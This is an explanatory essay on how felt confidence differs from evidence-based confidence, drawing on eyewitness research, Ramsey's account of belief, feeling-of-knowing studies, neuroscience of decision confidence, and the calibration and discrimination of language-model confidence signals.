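# Felt confidence and evidential confidence in humans and language models

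## What separates feeling sure from having good evidence?

Confidence is the degree of certainty that goes with an answer. Psychologists treat it as part of metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* (Hoven, Lebreton and colleagues, 2019) describes a confidence judgement as the subjective feeling of being correct. Computer scientists study confidence in large language models, programs that answer questions by continuing a passage, which they learn to do from large amounts of text. The everyday word doesn't distinguish felt confidence from evidential confidence. Felt confidence is a person's experience of being sure, whatever caused it. Evidential confidence is the degree of certainty that the available evidence supports. The two are usually close enough that people don't need the distinction.

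Jennifer Thompson's case shows that a person can feel sure without having good evidence. In 1984 a man broke into her apartment in North Carolina and raped her. She studied his face during the attack so that she could identify him later. Within days she picked Ronald Cotton out of a set of police photographs, and then a live lineup. In *I Was Certain, but I Was Wrong*, Thompson (2000) wrote of the photo identification, "I was completely confident. I was sure." A jury convicted Cotton on her testimony. At a hearing before his second trial, in 1987, she saw Bobby Poole, who had reportedly boasted of the crime in prison, and said she had never seen him in her life. DNA tests in 1995 showed that Poole was the rapist.

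When Jennifer Thompson picked out Cotton's photograph, she sounded less certain than she later remembered. Zoukis reports in *Eyewitness (Mis)Identification in the Criminal Justice System* that she told detectives "I think this is the guy", asked whether she had done okay, and heard "You did great." In Frontline's interview *Jennifer Thompson*, she recalled her huge relief when officers told her after the lineup that she had chosen the same man as before. The officers' remarks gave her no new information about the attacker's face. The lineup identification was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Cotton was the only suspect in both the photographs and the lineup, according to the Innocence Project's *New Slate Series on Eyewitness Misidentification*, so she could have recognised him from his picture.

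One case cannot establish that the officers' remarks made her surer. Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026), in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, tested the effect directly. They showed 1,565 people a video of a staged assault and then four lineups each. After each choice, a randomly chosen message either praised the answer or cast doubt on it, and people then rated their confidence. They gave ratings above 70% after 45% of the praised responses and 19% of the doubted ones. Among people who had picked an innocent suspect, the figures were 50% and 18%. Because the message came after the choice, it cannot have altered the memory behind that choice.

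However, the praise included the claim that most people had given the same answer, which gave anyone who believed it some reason to become surer. The participants could not have known that the message was random. Their confidence also depended partly on memory. Bell and colleagues used a statistical model to separate choices based on recognising the culprit from guesses. For recognition-based choices, high confidence after doubt was at 72% of its level after praise, compared with 24% for guesses. Felt confidence depends partly on the evidence and partly on other cues, and psychologists have several accounts of what those cues are.

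Language models can be just as emphatic about false claims. Asked about the seahorse emoji, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced a unicorn, corrected itself, produced a wave, and then wrote that "there is definitely a seahorse emoji in the standard Unicode emoji set", according to Futurism's *In Its Confusion*. Unicode, the standard that defines the characters and emoji that devices share, has no seahorse. A proposal to add one failed in 2018, according to duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*. Many people are also sure they remember one, as heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* notes. Sonnet 4 wrote "definitely" even though its reply already contained two failed attempts to produce the emoji.

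A single wrong answer does not prove that someone was more confident than their evidence justified. Someone whose evidence justifies 95% confidence will still be wrong one time in twenty. Distinguishing bad luck from overconfidence requires a measure of confidence and a record of many answers.

### Ramsey on belief and feeling

Feeling sure may differ from believing strongly as well as from having evidence. The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that it does in *Truth and Probability* (1926). He wanted to put numbers on belief, since a rule telling people to believe something to degree two-thirds is empty unless "two-thirds" means something. He rejected measuring belief by the intensity of a feeling of conviction, because feelings are hard to put numbers on and, more seriously, because the beliefs we hold most firmly often come with practically no feeling at all.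 A person getting out of bed puts their whole weight on the floor without any feeling of conviction that it will hold, so measuring belief by feeling would wrongly count that belief as weak.

Ramsey proposed to measure belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it, which makes no use of how sure the person feels. His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is right and sees somebody across the fields who could confirm it. The more strongly the traveller believes the road is right, the shorter the detour worth making to ask. Let p be the traveller's degree of belief, L the loss from taking the wrong road, and c the loss from the longest detour the traveller would accept. Asking removes a 1 − p chance of losing L, so c = (1 − p) × L, which gives p = 1 − c/L. If the traveller would lose ten units by taking the wrong road and would give up at most one unit to ask, then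 p is 0.9.

Ramsey thought that the degree of a belief, like a time interval after Einstein, has no precise meaning until somebody specifies how to measure it, though the different methods agree well enough for many purposes. Three years later, he moved further from psychology. His postscript in *Probability and Partial Belief* recasts degrees of belief as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

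Experimenters today measure confidence with ratings as well as actions. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, trace the rating back to Peirce and Jastrow, whose observers graded their own judgements from 0, no preference for either answer, to 3, strong confidence. People have little incentive to rate themselves frankly, so some researchers ask for a wager instead, in which the participant keeps the stake if the answer was right and loses it if not. Wagers can also distort the measurement, as Ramsey saw, because people differ in how much they like gambling.

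A person can be ready to act on a belief without having good evidence for it. Thompson swore an oath on her identification and would have accepted a death sentence for the man she identified, so on Ramsey's measure her belief was about as strong as a belief can be. Ramsey also had a way to judge whether a belief deserves its strength. If a person always infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, the best degree of belief for that person to have is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This is very nearly the modern idea of calibration. But the proportion for all yellow toadstools doesn't show whether the person could do better by looking at the gills as well as the colour.

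### Three signals from a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers look for confidence in three places.

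Answer probability is the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. It is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, took the scores of the tokens for the available options, converted those alone into probabilities, and recorded the probability of the option the model chose. Longer answers are harder to measure because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35, even if the remaining probability belongs to other wordings of the same answer. Researchers correct for length in different ways, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the method of measurement can change which confidence signal looks better on the same answers. Answer probability therefore has no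 precise meaning until we specify how to measure it, as Ramsey said of time intervals.

Sampling agreement is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Answers vary because the software normally picks tokens with some randomness. If eight of ten replies name Canberra as Australia's capital, agreement is 0.8. Replies can also word the same answer differently, so researchers group them by meaning. Zhang and colleagues drew five replies per question, used a second model to group them, and computed the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the replies spread over the groups and is low when agreement is high.

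Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is. In the same experiments, the models rated their answers from 0 to 10. The rating is a token generated by the same process as an answer such as "Canberra", and nothing in that process forces a "9" to match the probability of "Canberra". Zhang and colleagues found that the ratings and the probabilities were only weakly related from one question to the next.

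Token probability, agreement between samples and stated confidence all differ from evidential confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model consistently answered correctly and reframed them slightly, for instance by first adding a few lines in the voice of a child with a school project. Some answers became wrong, although the facts had not changed. Between 10% and 40% of those wrong answers had certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, whether the researchers measured certainty by token probability or by semantic entropy. Agreement can be just as misleading. In one example from *Semantic Energy* (2025), five samples all give the same wrong answer, so the semantic entropy is zero, the best possible score. The seahorse example shows that stated confidence can also mislead.

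A model's stated confidence can be compared to felt confidence in people, because both are signs of certainty that may or may not follow the evidence. This comparison doesn't imply that the model has experiences. Pairing the model's answer probability with evidential confidence seems doubtful, because that probability describes what the model is disposed to write. This makes it more like Ramsey's readiness to act than like the support that evidence gives. We have to check the model's answers to find out whether the probability follows that support.

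### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence figure means little on its own. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports an audit that included a quiz about reading charts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and got 97.1% of the answers right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated almost the same average confidence, 97.8%, but got 84.3% right.

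Calibration is how closely confidence levels match the share of answers that are right at each level. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| System | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
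| B | 99% | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| B | 90% | 40 | 13 | 32.5% |

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped by stated confidence, and ECE is the average gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that are right, weighted by group size. A perfect score is 0. System A has one group and no gap, so its ECE is 0. System B's ECE is 0.6 × (0.99 − 0.95) + 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.325) = 0.024 + 0.230, or about 0.25. Nearly all of that comes from the 40 answers given at 90% confidence, fewer than a third of which are right.

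The usual score for discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In System A, every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. System B has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 57 × 27 = 1,539 of them, and another 522 are ties, which count as 261. System B's AUROC is therefore 1,800 / 2,100, or about 0.86.

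If someone has time to check only 40 of the 100 answers, System A gives them no basis for choosing which ones, so they will catch about 12 of the 30 errors. With System B, they can check the 40 answers marked 90% and catch 27. System B is therefore good for sorting answers despite being badly overconfident, while System A is useless for this even though it is calibrated. System B is also easier to repair. Anyone with a record of its past answers can read "99%" as 95% and "90%" as about a third, which removes the calibration error without changing the ranking, as long as new questions resemble the old ones. Relabelling can't help System A, because all its answers would still share a single value. Its perfect ECE leaves the same gap as in the toadstool example, since it reflects the right proportion for the whole class but gives no information about any particular case.

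*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a real counterpart to System B. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra draw up a list of 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis. It was to include only those it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. The researchers dropped 13 entries, mostly because the problem had already been solved or its wording was defective. The model's average forecast on the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but it solved only 9, or 10.3%. Its ECE was 0.513 and its AUROC was 0.714. Four of the nine solved problems were among the 17 with forecasts of 75% or more. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were so few successes, but a mathematician deciding how to allocate computing time would have done better with these forecasts than without them.

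Flat confidence like System A's also occurs, usually without the good calibration. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could identify a teenager's writing. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence carried almost no information about which of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right (a correlation of 0.12). Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong, so anyone who checked their least confident answers first would have tended to check correct ones.

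## Where does the human feeling of knowing come from, and when is it right?

Psychologists use the term "feeling of knowing" for the sense that one knows an answer, or would recognise it, before producing it. For example, someone who spots a famous actor on a plane may remember several of his films and fail to name him, but still feel certain that the name is in memory. The feeling is useful for studying where felt confidence comes from, because the person has no answer yet to evaluate and must be relying on something else.

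Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, devised the test that researchers still use. People first try to recall the answers to a set of questions. For each answer they can't recall, they judge whether they would recognise it if they saw it. They then take a multiple-choice test on the same questions to check those judgements. Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and found that the feeling was a relatively accurate guide to whether an answer was in memory, as measured by whether people went on to recognise it.

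A tip-of-the-tongue state is more intense than an ordinary feeling of knowing, and recall also seems imminent. *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991) reports that people have one about once a week and recall the word during it about half the time. In *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, Brown and McNeill (1966) induced the state by reading 56 students the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism". Students who felt sure they knew a word but couldn't recall it guessed its first letter and number of syllables, and wrote down any other words that came to mind. In pilot interviews, people in this state seemed to be in "mild torment, something like the brink of a sneeze".

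The students reported 360 of these states. In 233 of them, the student either accepted the word the researchers read out or named a different word they had been looking for. In those cases, the students had guessed the first letter correctly 57% of the time. Similar-sounding words that came to mind, such as "Saipan" for "sampan", began with the right letter 49% of the time, compared with 8% for words similar only in meaning. It seemed that the students had retrieved part of the word and that this part made them feel close to the rest.

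Cleary and Schwartz (2025) note in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* that Brown and McNeill collected no guesses from students who had failed to recall a word but were not in a tip-of-the-tongue state, so they had nothing to compare the 57% with. Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2023) collected guesses both in and out of the state. Averaged over several of their experiments, first-letter guesses were right about 11% of the time in the state and 8% of the time otherwise, according to Scientific American's *That Tip-of-the-Tongue Feeling May Be an Illusion*. But people believed their guess was right 58% of the time in the state and only 7% of the time outside it. The 1966 figure is probably higher partly because Brown and McNeill counted only the cases in which the student turned out to know the word.

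In earlier research, people picked the right answer from a list 55% of the time after a tip-of-the-tongue state and 42% of the time without one. So the feeling is still a modest guide to whether someone knows the word, but it is a very poor guide to whether the letter they have in mind is correct. Cleary suggests that the usual explanation may be backwards: something triggers the feeling, which then drives people to search for fragments, most of which are wrong.

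### Direct access or inference

Hart believed that the feeling of knowing comes from a monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory. Such a monitor would let a person give up at once on a question whose answer isn't there. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares it to a computer's file directory, which lists the name of every file so that the user doesn't have to open them. Psychologists call this the direct-access view. With this view, it is easy to explain why the feeling is usually right, but harder to explain why it is sometimes wrong.

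On the inferential view, people who can't retrieve an answer estimate whether they know it from cues that usually go with knowing, because they can't detect the answer itself. They rarely notice themselves doing so. If this view is right, a misleading cue should make people feel that they know things they don't, whereas it should make no difference if a monitor detects the answer directly.

Lynne Reder proposed that the feeling of knowing comes from the familiarity of the question. People read the question, find its terms familiar, and quickly feel that they can answer, before they have searched for anything. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) describes Reder's game-show procedure, in which people had to say very quickly whether they knew an answer and could do so faster than they could retrieve it. Several experiments also found that showing people words from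 the question in advance strengthened the feeling, while showing them the answer in advance did not.

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, used arithmetic to separate familiarity with a question from memory of its answer. People practised problems with two-digit numbers, some of them many times. Each time a problem appeared, they had less than a second to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. The researchers then kept the numbers from some of the practised problems but changed the operation, for example from 23 + 27 to 23 × 27. The more often people had seen the two numbers together, the more often they chose to retrieve, even though they had never learned the answer to the new problem. This result is very hard to explain if the feeling of knowing comes from a monitor that detects stored answers.

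Koriat proposed a different cue, which he called accessibility. When people search for an answer, fragments come to mind, such as a first letter, a related name, or the place where they learned it. The more fragments come to mind, and the more easily they come, the stronger the feeling of knowing. People usually can't tell directly which fragments are right, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling too. The feeling is still usually a good guide, because people who have learned something tend to come up with more right fragments about it than wrong ones.

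Earlier experiments had connected the feeling to partial information, but they could not test this theory. Schacter and Worling (1985), in *Attribute Information and the Feeling-of-Knowing*, found that when people felt they would know a word they had failed to recall, they were better at identifying its attributes, such as whether it meant something good or bad. Koriat objected that if people feel they know because they have *correct* fragments, we still have to explain how they can tell that the fragments are correct. He needed an experiment that also counted incorrect fragments.

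He showed 30 students a string of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second. They spent the next 18 seconds naming the ink colours of words, which stopped them from rehearsing. They then reported as many letters as they could remember, and they lost all their points for a string if they got a single letter wrong, which discouraged guessing. Finally, they rated from 0 to 100 their chance of picking the string out of eight options, and then tried to pick it.

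| Letters reported | Average feeling of knowing | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

The feeling rose with the number of letters reported, and recognition mostly did too. Koriat then compared trials with the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. In 19 of 20 comparisons, people with more wrong letters felt surer that they would recognise the string. But they were less likely to recognise it in 15 of 19 comparisons. Two students each reported four wrong letters on a trial, and their ratings averaged 90. Both had reported the string from the previous trial.

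The feeling was useful overall because 89% of the letters people reported were correct. In his second study, Koriat tested the feeling when recall is less accurate. He gave 36 students 95 general-knowledge questions, many chosen because they tend to bring wrong answers to mind. When asked to name the first Roman emperor, for example, 14 students gave an answer, and none said Augustus. For each question, whether or not they had recalled anything, the students rated their chance of picking the right answer from four options. They later took the multiple-choice test.

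Across all the questions, students recognised 68% of the answers they felt surer about and 43% of those they felt less sure about. The correlation between feeling and recognition was 0.69 for questions that mostly brought correct answers to mind and −0.05 for the deceptive questions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. When students felt surest about a deceptive question, they gave themselves a 94% chance of recognising the answer but recognised it 30.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

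In the same study, students gave an average rating of 95 when they had recalled the right answer and 84 when they had recalled a wrong one, so they seemed to have some idea of which answers were right. A defender of direct access could cite this result, but Koriat suggests that the students were judging by speed, since his earlier experiments had found that correct information comes to mind faster. This is plausible, though he didn't measure speed in this study. He also observed how much came to people's minds instead of controlling it. Reder's experiments are stronger evidence of a cause, because they changed the cue without changing what the person knew.

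The familiarity of a question and the information that comes to mind probably both contribute to the feeling of knowing. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity acts first. People quickly answer "don't know" to an unfamiliar question, but a familiar one prompts them to search their memory, and what they find then shapes the feeling. Being in a group may be another cue. Rousseau and Kashur (2021), in *Socially Shared Feelings of Imminent Recall*, found that people have more tip-of-the-tongue states when they try to remember in small groups. They had conjectured that people expect a group to remember more than one person would, and so feel closer to an answer. Psychologists largely abandoned direct-access models in the 1990s, according to Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*.

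### Feelings and deliberate judgements

People can estimate their own knowledge by reasoning or by feeling. A person who has never studied South Africa can conclude that they probably don't know the name of its third-largest river. Fernández Velasco and Loev call this a metacognitive judgement, which people reach by explicit and deliberate reasoning. A metacognitive feeling comes from an automatic evaluation that the person doesn't observe. In their example, contestants on the television quiz *University Challenge* often press the buzzer before the question has finished. If they waited until they had the answer, the other team would buzz first, so they act on a feeling that the answer will come.

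Felt confidence and evidential confidence can differ, and people can use one to correct the other. Somebody who feels sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia might become less sure after remembering that many countries' capitals aren't their largest cities. Koriat (2000) argues that feelings connect automatic processes to controlled ones, because people don't choose the cues that produce a feeling but can decide how to respond to it. They might search their memory for longer, look the answer up or keep quiet.

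Someone who rates their confidence at 70 may be describing a feeling or the conclusion of an argument, and the rating doesn't show which. This is one reason Koriat used meaningless strings of consonants, which give people very little to reason about. With ordinary questions, a confidence rating probably mixes the two, so it is an imperfect measure of both felt confidence and evidence.

### How feelings of confidence go wrong

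Things that we process easily tend to seem familiar, and things that seem familiar tend to seem true. Psychologists call this ease fluency, and repetition is the simplest way to increase it. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings rose with each session for statements that were repeated every time, but not for new ones. Repetition can be evidence, for instance when several independent witnesses say the same thing. But these students heard the repeated statements from the same experimenters, so they had no new reason to believe them.

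Fluency also affects confidence in answers that people produce themselves. Kelley and Lindsay (1993), in *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing*, had people read a list of words before a general-knowledge test. Some of the words were correct answers and others were related but wrong. Having read an answer made people more likely to give it, quicker to give it and more confident in it, even when it was wrong. The answer came to mind easily because they had just seen it, but they took that ease as a sign that they knew it.

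Cues that people never see can affect how difficult a task feels. In *Subjective experience of difficulty depends on multiple cues* (Desender, Van Opstal and Van den Bussche, 2017), 31 people pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed, then said whether responding had felt more or less difficult. Just before each arrow, the researchers flashed a smaller one too briefly for anyone to make out. When people responded correctly, they called it easy 85% of the time if the hidden arrow pointed the same way, and 57% if it pointed the opposite way. Responding also felt easier when they pressed the same key twice in a row, although this had no detectable effect on their errors. People rated difficulty, which is related to confidence but isn't the same thing.

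Koriat later extended his account from missing answers to confidence in a chosen answer. In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), he proposes that a person choosing between two answers brings to mind a small sample of considerations, each favouring one answer. The person picks the answer with more support, and their confidence depends on how consistently the sample supports it. People with similar experience draw on roughly the same considerations, so those who pick the popular answer tend to be more confident than those who pick the unpopular one, even when the popular answer is wrong.

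Suppose, for example, that people are asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, and 70% of the considerations that might come to mind favour Sydney. Each person thinks of three. All three favour Sydney with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so about 78% of people will wrongly choose Sydney. Of those people, 0.343 / 0.784, or 44%, will have thought of nothing that favours Canberra. The other 21.6% will choose Canberra, but all three considerations favour Canberra with probability only 0.3³ = 0.027, so just 0.027 / 0.216, or 12.5%, of them will have thought of nothing that favours Sydney. The people who are wrong will therefore be surer on average than the people who are right.

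Koriat found this pattern in 1976, long before he had the model. In an experiment that his 1995 paper describes, English speakers guessed the meanings of words from unrelated languages and rated their confidence. More confident people were more likely to be right on words that most people got right, and more likely to be wrong on words that most people got wrong. The popular answer is correct on most questions that psychologists ask, so the model explains why confidence usually tracks accuracy as well as why it sometimes fails to. Agreement among a language model's sampled answers has a similar weakness.

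Vivid memories can inspire confidence without being reliable. Psychologists use the term "flashbulb memories" for the detailed memories many people have of where they were when they heard shocking news. In *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*, Talarico and Rubin (2003) asked 54 Duke University students on 12 September 2001 to describe how they had heard about the previous day's attacks, along with an ordinary event from the same few days. They questioned the students again 1, 6 or 32 weeks later.

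Students' memories of the attacks and of the ordinary event became less consistent with their original descriptions over time, at about the same rate. Students also came to report less vivid memories of the ordinary event and less belief in their accuracy, while vividness and belief stayed high for the attacks. A consistent memory could still be inaccurate, because the student's first description could have been wrong. But when two descriptions contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and the students' belief in their memories did not reflect how often this happened.

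### When confidence is informative

These failures are easy to overgeneralise, because researchers often produce them deliberately. Koriat, for example, had to search for deceptive questions. With ordinary material, feelings of knowing have repeatedly predicted recognition better than chance, so they are worth using even though they are fallible. His students' ratings for strings of consonants were both informative and well calibrated.

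Feelings of knowing may also be associated with better confidence judgements later. Pournaghdali, Schwartz and Soto (2025), in *Tip-of-the-Tongue and Feeling-of-Knowing Experiences Enhance Metacognitive Sensitivity of Confidence Evaluation*, showed 70 students photographs of 400 famous people and 200 unknown ones. When students couldn't recall a name, they said whether it was on the tip of their tongue and whether their feeling of knowing was high or low. They then saw a name, judged whether it was the right one, and rated their confidence in that judgement from 1 to 4.

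Students were much more confident in their judgement after a tip-of-the-tongue state (an average of 3.08) than without one (1.48), and after a high feeling of knowing (2.94) than after a low one (1.44). Higher confidence could just be overconfidence, so the researchers also used a statistical model to estimate how well the ratings distinguished correct from incorrect judgements. The ratings did so only at chance when there was no sign of either experience, and improved as the experience grew stronger. A second experiment, in which 47 students answered general-knowledge questions, gave the same pattern.

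The word "enhance" in the title implies a causal effect that the design cannot establish. The researchers could not assign tip-of-the-tongue states at random, and people presumably have them more often for faces they know something about. That knowledge could both produce the feeling and make the later confidence more accurate. Fleming and Dolan note that people generally judge their own performance more accurately on tasks they are better at, which makes this explanation more likely. Pournaghdali and colleagues list several possible mechanisms, including that the feeling prompts people to search harder, which gives them better information to judge by. The study does show that confidence is most reliable when it follows a strong feeling of knowing.

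The most consequential defence of confidence concerns eyewitnesses. Psychologists spent decades warning courts that a confident witness can be wrong, as Jennifer Thompson was. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that this warning applies to confidence in the courtroom, and that a witness's confidence at the first identification is highly informative if the police run the test properly. They set out five conditions:

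- The lineup contains only one suspect, and the police know that everyone else in it is innocent.
- The suspect doesn't stand out.
- The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer running the lineup doesn't know which person is the suspect, and so can't give hints.
- The officer records the witness's confidence immediately, before anyone can comment on the choice.

In experiments with staged crimes that came close to these conditions, witnesses who identified the suspect with high confidence were right about 97% of the time, while those with low confidence were wrong much more often. Wixted and Wells also cite Brandon Garrett's study of people exonerated by DNA evidence. Garrett read 161 trial transcripts in which eyewitnesses had identified an innocent person, and in 57% of them the witness said they had not been certain at first. Thompson's hesitant first identification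 fits this pattern, and if Wixted and Wells are right, the police should have treated her hesitation as a warning.

The 97% figure depends on how often the suspect is guilty. In most of these experiments, the culprit appears in half of the lineups. An accuracy of 97% then means that confident identifications of guilty suspects outnumber those of innocent ones by about 32 to 1. If a police force is less careful about whom it puts in lineups, and only one suspect in five is guilty, there are four innocent suspects for every guilty one. The ratio then falls to about 8 to 1 and the accuracy to 89%, even though the witnesses are just as good as before.

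Other critics question whether the average relationship between confidence and accuracy should guide individual cases. Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019), in *Pitfalls in Using Eyewitness Confidence to Diagnose the Accuracy of an Individual Identification Decision*, argue that this relationship varies between witnesses and circumstances, often in ways that a court can't check. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Convicting with Confidence?*, accept that initial confidence can be valuable, but object to treating it as the most important sign of accuracy in real cases. They also think that its advocates have exaggerated what the DNA exonerations show. Many of the transcripts from those cases record a witness's initial confidence only as the witness remembered it at trial, months or years later.

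## How does the brain compute confidence, and can confidence change while accuracy does not?

Memory experiments have identified cues that make people feel surer, but they rarely show how sure a person should be, because nobody can measure how much evidence a memory contains. Neuroscientists avoid this problem by studying simple perceptual decisions, where they can control how clear the stimulus is. They can then compare an observer's confidence with the quality of the evidence, often while recording brain activity.

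On the first-order account, the brain computes confidence from the same signal that produced the decision, so anything that degrades the signal should impair both decisions and confidence judgments. On the second-order account, the brain computes confidence by evaluating the decision separately, so damage to that evaluation could impair a person's confidence judgments without affecting their decisions.

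### One signal for choice and confidence

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, showed two monkeys a cloud of dots, some of which drifted together to one side while the rest moved at random. The monkeys reported the direction by looking at one of two targets, and got a drink only if they were correct. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots had vanished. Looking at it always earned a drink about 80% as large. The monkeys couldn't tell in advance whether this safe option would appear, so they had to decide on a direction every time.

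The monkeys took the safe option more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, they were more accurate than on equally difficult trials where they had no such option. If they had only learned which displays were hard, with no sense of how well they had done on a particular trial, they would have skipped good and bad decisions alike, and their accuracy at each level of difficulty would have stayed the same. They also skipped selectively when the researchers replayed identical dots, so they must have been responding to something that varied inside them.

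Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex where each neuron is active before eye movements to a particular place. A neuron fired more as evidence built up for the target in its place, and less as evidence built up for the opposite target. On trials where the monkey later chose the safe option, firing had settled at an intermediate level before that option appeared. Firing varied less from trial to trial than it would have if this intermediate average came from a mixture of high and low trials. Random fluctuations in firing also predicted whether the monkey would choose the safe option, even after the researchers accounted for the strength and direction of the motion.

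Kiani and Shadlen explained the results with a simple model. Evidence accumulates until it reaches a limit or the dots disappear, and its sign determines the choice. The amount of evidence and the time it took to collect determine the probability that the choice is right, and the monkey takes the safe option when this probability is too low. The model closely predicted the monkeys' accuracy on trials where they turned down the safe option (R² = 0.95), even though the researchers had not used that accuracy to fit its three parameters. They concluded that the monkeys' behaviour can be explained without metacognition.

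Recordings alone cannot show that the signal causes both the choice and the confidence. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT* comes closer. It used the same kind of task and silenced small clusters of motion-sensitive neurons with a laser on half of the trials. This biased both the monkeys' choices and their use of the safe option, as the first-order account predicts, but the effect was temporary. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) recorded from many parietal neurons at once while monkeys chose when to answer. Shortly before the monkey responded, these neurons carried information about whether its choice was correct.

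### Confidence as a probability

To decide whether a neuron or an animal's behaviour reflects confidence, researchers need a definition that doesn't depend on asking anyone how they feel. Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs, in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*, define it as the probability that a choice is correct, given the choice and the internal evidence:

c = P(correct | internal evidence, choice)

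One precise version of evidential confidence is the probability that a choice is right, given the choice and the evidence that has reached the decision-maker, which noise in the eye or brain can distort. Anyone who reports this probability will be perfectly calibrated over many decisions. Whenever the probability is 0.8, the choice has by definition a 0.8 chance of being right, so on average 80% of such choices will be right.

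A less obvious signature of statistical decision confidence is that, as the stimulus gets clearer, average confidence rises on correct trials but falls on errors. Suppose rightward motion produces internal evidence that is positive on average, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The observer answers "right" if the evidence is above zero and "left" if it is below, and is more confident the further the evidence is from zero. The table shows the results when "right" is correct.

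| Average evidence | Share correct | Average distance from zero, correct trials | Average distance from zero, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no motion) | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 (weak motion) | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 2 (strong motion) | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

When the motion is strong, an error occurs only if noise pushes the evidence from around 2 to below zero. This is rare, and when it happens the evidence usually ends up only just below zero, so the observer has little confidence in the wrong answer. When the motion is weak, noise can easily push the evidence well below zero and produce a confident error.

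This explanation assumes that the observer doesn't know how strong the motion is on each trial. Hangya and colleagues note that the pattern can disappear if researchers group trials by difficulty, because the observer can then learn that a whole set is easy or hard. Not knowing the motion strength also makes the observer overconfident when there is no evidence. In Hangya and colleagues' framework, average confidence on such trials is 75%, but only half of the answers are right. The observer is underconfident on easier trials and so is still calibrated overall, which means that overconfidence on the hardest questions doesn't prove that someone is reasoning badly.

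People seem to follow at least part of this pattern. Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016), in *Signatures of a Statistical Computation in the Human Sense of Confidence*, compared people's confidence reports with the statistical definition of confidence and found signatures of that computation in the reports. This result ties felt confidence to evidence more closely than memory research with deceptive questions and misleading cues might suggest.

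### How long a rat will wait

The safe option in the monkey experiment is an imperfect measure of confidence. An animal that takes it doesn't report its decision, and might have taken it only because its attention lapsed. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) got both a choice and a graded measure of confidence from rats by making them wait for their reward.

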